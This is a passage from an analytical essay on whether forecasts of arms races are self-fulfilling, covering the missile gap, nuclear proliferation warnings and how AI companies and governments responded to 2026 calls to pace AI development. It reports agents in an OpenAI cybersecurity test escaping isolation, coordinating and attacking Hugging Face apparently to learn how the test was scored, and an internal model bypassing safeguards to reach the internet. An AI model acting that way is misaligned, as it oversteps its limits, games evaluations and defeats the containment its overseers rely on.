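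People believed the prediction of a German bomb and acted on it. Their actions did not lead Germany to build one, so the prediction was not self-fulfilling, but they did hasten a nuclear race with the Soviet Union. Belfield argues that the Soviet Union could test a bomb by 1949 only because its spies had stolen so much from the Manhattan Project, and that without the rushed American program, nuclear weapons might have arrived about a decade later. The decade is a guess, since physicists in several countries already knew that a bomb might be possible.

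### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In December, American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 500 ICBMs ready for use by some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961, as recorded in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Analysts feared that such a force could destroy American bombers on the ground. The agencies later lowered their forecasts, but not by nearly enough. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, compare the launchers forecast in early 1960 with the number the Soviet Union turned out to have:

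| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Agencies' joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. A CIA paper accepted this as fact that June. American analysts could monitor Soviet missile tests but could not search most of the places where the missiles might be, so they decided that a lack of evidence for missile sites did not mean there were none.

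Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile strength when the Soviet Union was behind the United States. When his son asked him at the time why he did it, he replied that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The historian Tim Naftali argues in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that the bluff encouraged the United States to build more and leave him further behind, which made his claim to be ahead self-defeating. An AI company that exaggerates its progress to impress investors risks a similar response from its rivals.

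Satellite photographs settled most of the argument. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, although the Air Force still believed there had been about 50 that summer, as the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows. (Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, recalled the new estimate as exactly four. That figure matches the later count of actual launchers, not the September estimate.)

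Belfield thinks the false alarm brought ICBMs forward by around five years. I doubt the effect was nearly that large. The United States tried to launch an ICBM in June 1957, before the first successful Soviet test, and had one in service by September 1959. The alarm more likely affected how many missiles the country built.

Even that effect is hard to separate from others, because the United States kept building missiles after officials stopped believing in the gap. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, told WGBH that he and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had concluded by February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favor. McNamara still settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. At the JFK Library, the journalist Fred Kaplan said that the White House had wanted 600, the Joint Chiefs 2,000 and the Air Force's bomber command 10,000. McNamara told Kennedy that 1,000 was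 the lowest number he could get the chiefs to accept.

Ellsberg told The Real News Network that officials who reviewed the planned forces after the new estimate asked only whether the forces were adequate, not whether they were too large. By then the missile program had funding and the support of generals, and its supporters could point to missiles the Soviet Union might build next. Correcting a false belief about a rival may achieve little once organizations have formed around that belief.

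The Soviet response is also difficult to trace. In October 1961 Gilpatric announced in a speech that the United States was ahead. Naftali thinks the speech made Khrushchev more aggressive and helped lead to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. The speech probably did not start the first wave of Soviet ICBM construction. A 1963 estimate published by the Office of the Historian lists 18 known launch complexes, all begun before December 1961, which was only weeks after the speech. The Soviet Union may still have been responding to the larger American program that Kennedy had announced earlier that year.

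The Soviet missile force did eventually overtake the American one. The Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente* attributes the buildup to Soviet determination not to suffer another humiliation like Cuba. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* gives more weight to the Soviet defense industry, which wanted to keep producing weapons. So something like the outcome the 1957 forecasters feared did happen, but years late, and the missile gap was at most one cause among several.

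### Forecasts of nuclear spread and nuclear war

In December 1960, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told American scientists that some nuclear bombs would certainly go off within ten years. In March 1963, Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975.

Both forecasts look badly wrong. By 1975 five countries had declared nuclear arsenals, India had tested a device, and Israel was widely believed to have weapons. Nobody had exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

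But both warnings were conditional. Kennedy said "unless we are successful" when asked about negotiations for a nuclear test ban. Snow was certain about what would happen if countries failed to agree on such a ban and the arms race accelerated and spread. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Countries without nuclear weapons that joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty promised not to acquire them.

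Kennedy said he kept working on the test ban because he feared nuclear spread, so the forecast clearly expressed a belief that affected policy, although it didn't start that policy. According to Naftali, Kennedy had secretly offered Khrushchev a compromise on a test ban in 1961. The historian John Prados disagreed with Naftali at the JFK Library, arguing that Kennedy was not ready to pursue what became the treaty until after the Cuban crisis. If Prados is right, the fear caused by the crisis may have done more than any forecast to bring about the treaty. Public alarm about radioactive fallout also helped.

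The case that warnings contributed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty is stronger. After China tested a bomb in 1964, President Johnson asked a committee led by Roswell Gilpatric to study the spread of nuclear weapons. It warned that the world was approaching a point of no return and recommended a much stronger effort to stop the spread, including a treaty. Again, though, the warning came after a real event, China's test, and the Soviet Union had its own reason to want a treaty because it feared a West German bomb.

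It is unclear whether the treaties kept the number of nuclear states down. Kennedy's figures may have been too high from the start, because a country that can build a bomb may not want one. The early missile forecasts had a similar flaw, because until 1960 the Defense Department told Congress how many missiles the Soviet Union could build rather than how many it probably would. Many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection or thought one too expensive. But Sweden had a weapons program, which it gave up in the 1960s, and South Korea and Taiwan later abandoned theirs under American pressure. Those cases suggest that the danger was real and that deliberate policy reduced it.

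I think the forecast of nuclear spread was partly self-defeating and partly too high. Snow's forecast is harder to judge. The test ban did not stop the arms race or China's bomb, so his condition was only half met, and I doubt the treaty deserves credit for preventing an explosion. One lucky decade also doesn't show that the risk was small. Belfield quotes Kennedy's later estimate that the chance of war during the Cuban crisis had been "between 1/3 and even". Even at those odds, peace was at least as likely as war, so Snow was wrong to call the outcome certain.

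### China's 2017 AI plan

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Scholars often trace the plan's urgency to the Go program AlphaGo, which had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie in May 2017. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military, argued that the 2016 match had caught military leaders' attention. Some scholars also think Chinese planners drew on AI reports that the Obama White House published in October 2016.

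Neither AlphaGo nor the American reports were predictions of unstoppable rivalry. AlphaGo was a demonstration, and the reports were largely about research funding, jobs and safety, although one showed that China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers on deep learning. The Chinese plan does describe AI as a new focus of international competition, but that belief in a rivalry could have come from what American companies had built and what the American government planned to fund.

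China had already listed AI among the priorities of a national internet policy in July 2015, eight months before AlphaGo's match against Lee. AlphaGo and the American reports may have made that existing policy more ambitious, but they didn't start it. Competition also didn't lead the plan's drafters to give up on oversight, since the plan called for AI laws, ethical rules and safety assessment.

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company, cited the plan's target dates when he urged the United States to take the competition more seriously. Each country's plans had become a reason for the other to hurry, though neither had needed a false rumor to start.

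### Whether claims of arms races are usually mistaken

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl drew a general warning from the German bomb and the missile gap in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). Their argument runs as follows:

1. In both cases, leading American experts believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy.
2. The enemy was not sprinting.
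3. The American sprint brought dangerous weapons forward.
4. Better intelligence could have prevented or delayed this.
5. AI is especially prone to such mistakes, because outsiders find software hard to verify and countries can easily fake progress.

They conclude that governments should demand good evidence that a rival is sprinting before starting their own sprint. But they accept that the scientists of 1942 were right to press for a bomb, given what those scientists knew.

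A commenter on Belfield's longer essay objected that this is partly hindsight. A leader who can't tell whether Hitler is building a bomb has to weigh both possible errors, and wrongly assuming that he isn't could be far worse. Belfield largely agreed, but replied that accurate information would still have been valuable, and that the buildups did not stop when it arrived. His reply seems right to me, because the objection justifies starting a program under uncertainty but not failing to look for evidence or ignoring it later.

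In *A Misleading Metaphor*, Costlow, Peters and Balzer (2023) dispute the idea of an arms race. They cite a classified RAND study finished in 1973 and a Defense Department history finished in 1981. Both found that the superpowers responded to each other slowly and selectively, with no tight link between one side's weapons and the other's. Harold Brown, a defense secretary in the 1970s, said of the Soviet Union: "When we build, they build. When we cut, they build." China kept a small nuclear force for decades while the superpowers built enormous ones.

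If countries barely react to each other's weapons, they probably react even less to each other's words, so b in the response function would be close to zero. But Costlow and colleagues accept that states respond to one another to some extent, even if slowly and selectively. They also want the United States to hedge with stronger nuclear forces, a policy that is easier to defend if rivals would build regardless.

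Belfield mentions another case that is closer to fatalism about oversight than the missile gap is. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention but assumed that the United States would cheat, although President Nixon had ended the American weapons program. The Soviet Union then ran the largest biological weapons program in history. If its leaders cheated because they expected cheating, their belief that the treaty would fail helped make it fail, as in an assurance game in which one side wrongly thinks the other is racing. The convention had no inspections that might have corrected their mistake. Belfield says only that this belief was part of the reason for the Soviet program, and he notes elsewhere that the program had a powerful industrial lobby of its own.

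### Why famous cases can mislead

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calls the bomb one of the most famous and well-studied examples of a transformative technology. Its fame makes it harder to judge how often predictions of rivalry cause races, because people remember the forecasts that preceded a bomb or a crisis and forget those that were followed by neither.

Suppose that out of 100 predictions of unstoppable rivalry, 20 helped cause a race and 80 did not. If historians write about 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, they will describe 16 predictions that helped cause races and 8 that didn't. A reader would think that two thirds of these predictions help cause races, when only one fifth do. These numbers are invented, and we can't work out the real ones from a handful of dramatic stories.

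Another commenter made this complaint about Belfield's essay, which discusses two false alarms at length but only briefly mentions errors in the other direction, such as the American expectation that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build a bomb. Belfield replied that he meant the essay as a cautionary tale, not as a claim that false alarms are more common. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) argued that after the missile gap, Americans came to believe they always overestimated Soviet forces when they were in fact underestimating them. A fairer test would start with a complete list of forecasts from some period, drawn up without regard to what happened next, and then count the results.

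### How AI companies differ from nuclear states

Fear of a competitor probably does less to speed up an AI company than fear of the Soviet Union did to speed up American missile building. An AI company can sell a better model to millions of customers, so it would keep improving its models even if it had no rivals, whereas a government earns nothing from the missiles it builds. AI companies, unlike the superpowers, are also subject to a government's authority.

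Companies can use each other's released products, so they know much more about them than the CIA knew about Soviet missiles. They know less about unreleased models. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that traditional arms control suits AI badly because AI's civilian and military uses are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. Satellite photographs could show that a launch site was empty, but photographs of a data center don't show what its computers are doing. False beliefs about a rival's AI could therefore be harder to correct than false beliefs about its missiles.

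AI also poses a different danger from nuclear weapons, which mainly threaten a country when others have them and so give it a reason to want its own. An AI system that its developers can't control would endanger them even if they won the race. An American leader who wrongly believed in a missile gap could still expect more missiles to deter an attack, but an AI company that wrongly believes its rival is about to win may rush to finish a system that harms everyone, including the company.

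AI companies also have less time to discover such a mistake. American intelligence took almost four years to correct its estimates of Soviet missiles, and the United States could spend those years building without immediate disaster. In AI, four years covers the whole period from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to late 2026.

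## How AI companies responded to the warnings of 2026

In 2026, some of the AI companies' reactions to insiders' warnings became visible within weeks, whereas during the Cold War it could take years to find out what a rival had done after a forecast. The months from July to early December therefore offer a rough test of the two hypotheses.

If companies mainly learned from the warnings that nobody would stop, they should have brought training and releases forward, cited their rivals' conduct as the reason, and used any competitor's pause to gain ground. If the warnings mainly led companies to cooperate, they should have made sacrifices they had refused to make before, at least partly because others were making them too. The warnings may also have made little difference, in which case companies' actions should follow accidents, elections and pressure from investors more closely than anyone's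 statements.

Prominent insiders rarely made fatalist claims in public, so these months can show more about conditional warnings than about fatalism.

### From the July letter to September 12

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on July 30 that, according to Sam Altman, the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause model training. Altman also said on a podcast that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

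The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out the same month with 1,171 signatures. It starts from a premise close to the race justification, that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. But it reaches a conditional conclusion, that the US government should support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

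John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Any executive could now see which senior people at rival companies had signed, and knew that those rivals could see the same list. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

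However, the signers made only their worry common knowledge, and none promised to slow down if others did. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the government was already restricting AI models. Vague wording makes it easier to collect signatures, but rivals learn less from it about what any one signer would do.

On August 18, Axios reported, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. Pachocki's essay and Coxon's resignation followed in early September, and on September 12 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons:

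- Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.
- The agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Neither reason is a colleague's warning, but Amodei did link to Pachocki's essay as evidence that self-improvement was starting across the industry. An insider's statement may therefore have helped by giving a rival information about OpenAI's research, rather than a prediction that OpenAI would never stop.

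In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". By September he had become more worried, but he still thought that companies could reduce the danger. He explained that he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little about those problems from them. If that is the real reason he changed his mind about a slowdown, improvements in the models influenced him more than any statement did.

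### Nine hours of agreement

The other companies' leaders replied the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times (US Eastern):

- 10 a.m.: Amodei publishes his essay.
- About 11 a.m.: Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), writes that "Dario is right."
- 12:30 p.m.: Altman agrees that "we need to pace the frontier".
- 7 p.m.: Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, calls the direction correct but says the details need work.

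Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to the companies in the race, disagreed.

The leaders' statements were common knowledge among them, because each spoke where the others would see it and three answered a rival by name. A company that had believed no competitor would even discuss a slowdown had good reason to change its mind by that evening.

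It had less reason to believe that the others would slow down. Altman had talked about pacing in July, and a Google researcher who signed the July letter noted that Hassabis had publicly supported having the ability to slow down. Musk's reply was probably the most informative, because he had pointedly stayed out of similar calls before. But his company trailed the leaders and would gain if they slowed down, so he had a selfish reason to agree.

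In the invented example, a company says it would slow down if others did, which raises a rival's confidence that it would do so only from 50% to 60%. If all three companies make such statements, the chance that all three would slow down rises from 12.5% to about 22%, still far below a threshold of 2/3.

### Why two of Amodei's three steps depend on others

Amodei proposed a plan in three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

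1. Embedded evaluators: each leading company admits them to check whether it keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents.
2. Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

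Anthropic committed to the first step alone. A company can let evaluators in regardless of what its rivals do, without losing much speed. Evaluators also make the other two steps more feasible, because a limit on speed does little good if nobody can tell which companies are obeying it.

The second step is an agreement, so a company can't take it alone, and some forms of coordination might be illegal without government support. The third step requires the US government and a foreign government. According to Amodei, democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and that limit applies here too.

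ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how Amodei ranked possible global agreements by feasibility. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest, followed by testing models before release and then a speed limit on self-improving AI. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country able to deter the other. He argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage.

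That argument is only as good as the verification, which is harder for AI research than for missiles.

### A dare and a lawsuit

Late on September 12, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop", as Berkowitz reported.

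Sacks's dare is a reasonable test of the companies that accept it, since one that makes a real sacrifice without being forced to is probably sincere. But a company that waits could be insincere or could just doubt its rivals. Sacks also argued that day, as others did, that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. If he is right, even a sincere company has a reason to refuse the dare.

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in Northern California, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable, and that most of the coordination took place on September 12.

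American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, but not from reaching the same decision independently. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that an essay and three approving replies amount to an agreement. As far as public reports show, no judge had ruled on that by early December.

Whatever its merits, the suit shows why it is hard for AI companies to reassure one another. They need to say publicly and specifically that they will hold back if the others do, but the more specific they are, the more their statements resemble an illegal deal. Lawfare argues that uncertainty about the law discourages safety cooperation and that a joint pause is the hardest case. It quotes one leading company as saying it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This closely matches an assurance game, but a cautious lawyer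 might advise the company not to repeat the statement.

Huamani reports that Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies need not wait for one. Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Altman is right about many useful steps, since no company needs a waiver to admit evaluators or delay its own model. An agreement between two companies on when and for how long to slow down carries more legal risk. The plaintiffs in an antitrust suit against four AI companies say they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), so companies could still do that even if the plaintiffs won.

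### What the companies did

| Company | What its leaders said | What it did by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Companies must slow down, with legal limits for all | Admitted embedded evaluators, delayed training its next model, paused general releases of new frontier models, sold shares to the public |
| OpenAI | Agreed, and promised to admit embedded evaluators | Paused some training in August and September, put off its share offering |
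| Google | The direction is correct | No comparable delay known |
| SpaceXAI | Amodei is right | No comparable delay known |

OpenAI paused twice after its own systems had escaped its controls. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access.

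These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while even though its rivals may not. They are much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI trusts those rivals, because a company that can't contain its models has its own reasons to stop, including lawsuits and the risk of a worse accident. It would probably stop even in a prisoner's dilemma.

OpenAI's delayed share offering also has a doubtful connection to the events of September 12. Altman told Fortune that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Fortune released the interview on the day of Amodei's essay but had recorded it the day before, so the essay did not cause the delay unless Altman already knew what Amodei would publish. Pachocki's essay and Coxon's resignation came early enough to have influenced the decision, but so did the Hugging Face break-in.

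### How much the evaluators can see

Anthropic's use of independent evaluators is the clearest case of a company doing what it said it would do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

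The arrangement predates the essay, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes work at the company that started on August 12, a month before Amodei made his commitment, and METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The September announcement publicized and extended a relationship that might well have continued anyway.

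METR has shown some independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Rivals have more reason to believe an evaluator's reassurances when it also publishes this kind of disagreement.

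Anthropic could still require METR to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep out information that could help other developers build AI faster. This may be a good reason, since publishing such information would make the race between developers worse. But competition therefore limited what the public could learn from the most open step any of these companies took. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material, so readers know where to be cautious.

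ABC News reported that Altman called embedded evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since done so on similar terms. If it has, Anthropic's example probably helped, because Altman made the promise in response to it. That would be better evidence for Amodei's "Race to the Top" than his own recollections about hiring.

### Fourteen days

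On November 30 Amodei published his second essay and announced several more steps that Anthropic was taking alone. Parekh lists them:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to at least January.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work.
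- It moved dozens of technical staff from model building to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior people.
- It paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse.

Amodei described these as experiments, not permanent commitments. Even so, they cost more than an endorsement on social media. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had caused the delay, which was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. (Christiano had argued two weeks earlier that companies should fix their security before improving their models further, though he wanted a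 much longer stop.)

Six weeks uses up 12% to 23% of the lead over China if that lead is 6 to 12 months, which Amodei says it rarely exceeds. If the lead is two or three months, as Asia Society estimated, six weeks uses up roughly half of it or more.

The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. He suggested that companies should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days grossly inadequate. He calculates that if we are six model generations away from losing control, the 14-day waits would add 84 days in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540.

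Even 84 days is too high, as Häggström acknowledges, because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait, when researchers would continue working with the previous model. If the new model makes their research 25% faster, 14 days of work without it would take 11.2 days with it, so a 14-day wait delays them by only 2.8 days. A 90-day wait would delay them by 18. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the delays rise to 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore has little effect now but would have more as models became better at AI research, which is when a speed limit would matter most.

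The gap between 14 days and 60 or more roughly indicates how much competition weakens a company's restraint. Amodei evidently thinks the longer wait would be better if everyone observed it. But beliefs about rivals may not explain the whole gap. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the shorter period partly to pressure from investors. A company may also want to test a rule before applying it in full.

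Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop whether or not others do, a policy known as SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The debate over SURA is partly about how others would respond. If one company's stop shocked governments and rivals into acting, it could slow the race far more than the loss of that company's work alone. If they carried on, the world would lose one of its more cautious developers and gain little time. Anthropic's six-week delay is too small and too recent to show which would happen. Häggström also argues that, however others respond, a company on course to destroy the world has a moral duty to take any chance to delay that.

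### Whether anyone raced ahead during OpenAI's pauses

If companies acted mainly out of fear of rivals, a competitor should have sped up when OpenAI stopped. No good public evidence shows whether any did.

METR came closest to being able to check whether a rival sped up while OpenAI paused. Its staff were inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, which covers both of OpenAI's announced pauses. But they were measuring changes over many months, and data of that kind would not show an 11-day change. Companies also plan large training runs long in advance, so a rival could hardly have started an extra one between September 20 and October 1. Finding no speedup would therefore be weak evidence of cooperation.

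Better evidence would come from dated records of how many chips each company used to improve capabilities before, during and after a rival's pause. Embedded evaluators at two companies could compare these records without publishing anything useful to a competitor. A longer pause would also be a better test. Anthropic's delay will last at least six weeks, and its rivals have known about it since November 30.

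OpenAI resumed its training on October 1, and Anthropic's delay began in November. If the companies had agreed to slow down, they would probably have done so at the same time. Instead, each slowed while the other was free to continue, which contradicts the strongest fatalist claim, that no company will ever slow down alone. The timing also suggests that neither was simply matching the other's restraint.

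### Whether development slowed

The two available measures of pace both show development speeding up in 2026. One is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In November, OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on its own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

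The data OpenAI published on November 22 provide almost no evidence of how the company responded to the September warnings. They came out only ten weeks after Amodei's first essay, and those weeks make up at most about a quarter of the fast period. OpenAI had also planned and paid for many of those weeks' experiments earlier. Any slowdown that began in September or later would appear mainly in 2027.

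The other measure is METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it.

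AP (2026) noted the contrast between the finding and Anthropic's own calls for a slowdown. But the figures are poor evidence that pessimistic talk sped up the race, because the acceleration began in late 2025, before any of the 2026 warnings, and METR's explanation for it has little to do with anyone's beliefs about rivals.

The delays are small compared with the speedup. If Anthropic worked at twice its former pace but made no progress for six weeks, it would still make about 1.8 years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

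### What else could explain the slowdown

The Hugging Face break-in is the strongest alternative explanation. It came before the September warnings and caused OpenAI's first pause, and Amodei gave it and faster progress in AI as his two reasons for changing his mind. Both also helped to produce the warnings, so a warning and a delay can occur close together without one causing the other. The break-in may still have had a larger effect because insiders explained what it implied. Amodei noted that it did minimal economic damage, and without that explanation many executives might have treated it as an embarrassment only for OpenAI.

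Governments forced some of the delays to AI releases in 2026, so these should not be counted as voluntary restraint. Fortune reported that by late July, export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

The elections gave companies another motive. Amodei's first essay appeared 52 days before the midterms, when members of Congress were demanding action and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. But if the public emphasis on safety had been an "election-season psyop", Anthropic would have had no need to announce its most costly steps four weeks after the vote. The new Congress was likely to regulate AI, which gave Anthropic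 a new political reason to act, so the timing is stronger evidence against Sacks's version of the theory than against political motives in general.

Commercial interest is harder to rule out. Karpf observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was telling investors about a market worth $30 trillion. The company therefore stood to gain from rules that froze the race. It also went public in November, while OpenAI waited. Anthropic's shares rose 7% to 8% in early trading when it announced the training delay on November 30.

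That price rise may mean that investors thought safety work would protect the business, or that they had feared a longer delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports unconfirmed rumors that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption, which could have moved the price in either direction. Still, a company that expected its investors to react badly to any delay would have learned that they sometimes don't, and so would its rivals.

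Nolan's account suggests that warnings might also have worked by turning employees and the public against Anthropic. Such opposition can give a company more reason not to race, even if its opinion of its rivals doesn't change. Anthropic had lost the support of several prominent safety researchers, and on November 19, the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Coxon was one of the speakers. Anthropic's records would show whether this opposition influenced the company. It had planned to start pretraining in November, so if it decided to delay before the middle of that month, the protest came too late to be the cause.

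## How governments responded to the warnings of 2026

Two of the three steps in Dario Amodei's September plan need governments to act, and officials in the United States and China replied to his essay within two days.

The US administration had rejected a slowdown before Amodei published. On September 8, the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." According to Axios, he also said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

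Better intelligence about China could, in principle, correct a mistaken belief that it won't pause. Bessent's remark about falling behind is harder to answer. In the first assurance game, a player that held back while its rival raced lost 2, so it would hold back only if it thought the chance of its rival doing the same was at least 2/3. If the loss were 50, that threshold would be about 98%. A government that took Bessent literally would keep racing even if it thought China would probably stop.

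President Trump gave a different reason on September 13, when he played down calls for his administration to slow AI development by saying that the United States was ahead of China (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). On September 29 he promised never to stifle the technology and said "we're leading by a lot". He also described a race with a winner, a loser and no second place (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

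Amodei's reasoning implies that a big lead should leave more room for caution, but Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything with China on AI because the United States was leading. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked. Bessent also opposed a pause, but because China might get ahead. If the administration would refuse to slow down in either case, its choice depends little on its beliefs about China, and a pessimistic insider could hardly have changed it.

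The administration's policy also predated the September warnings. Its proposal was public by July 1. AGORA's machine-generated summary of it, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), describes a plan to promote innovation without new regulatory bodies and to override state AI laws.

The administration wouldn't slow a company down to make its models safer, but it did restrict AI when it saw a danger from China. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that officials had pressured Anthropic to disable worldwide access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its best models, after a hacking incident linked to China.

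### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. He ordered federal agencies to use it the same day.) The executives were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document that asks companies training and deploying frontier models for four layers of control:

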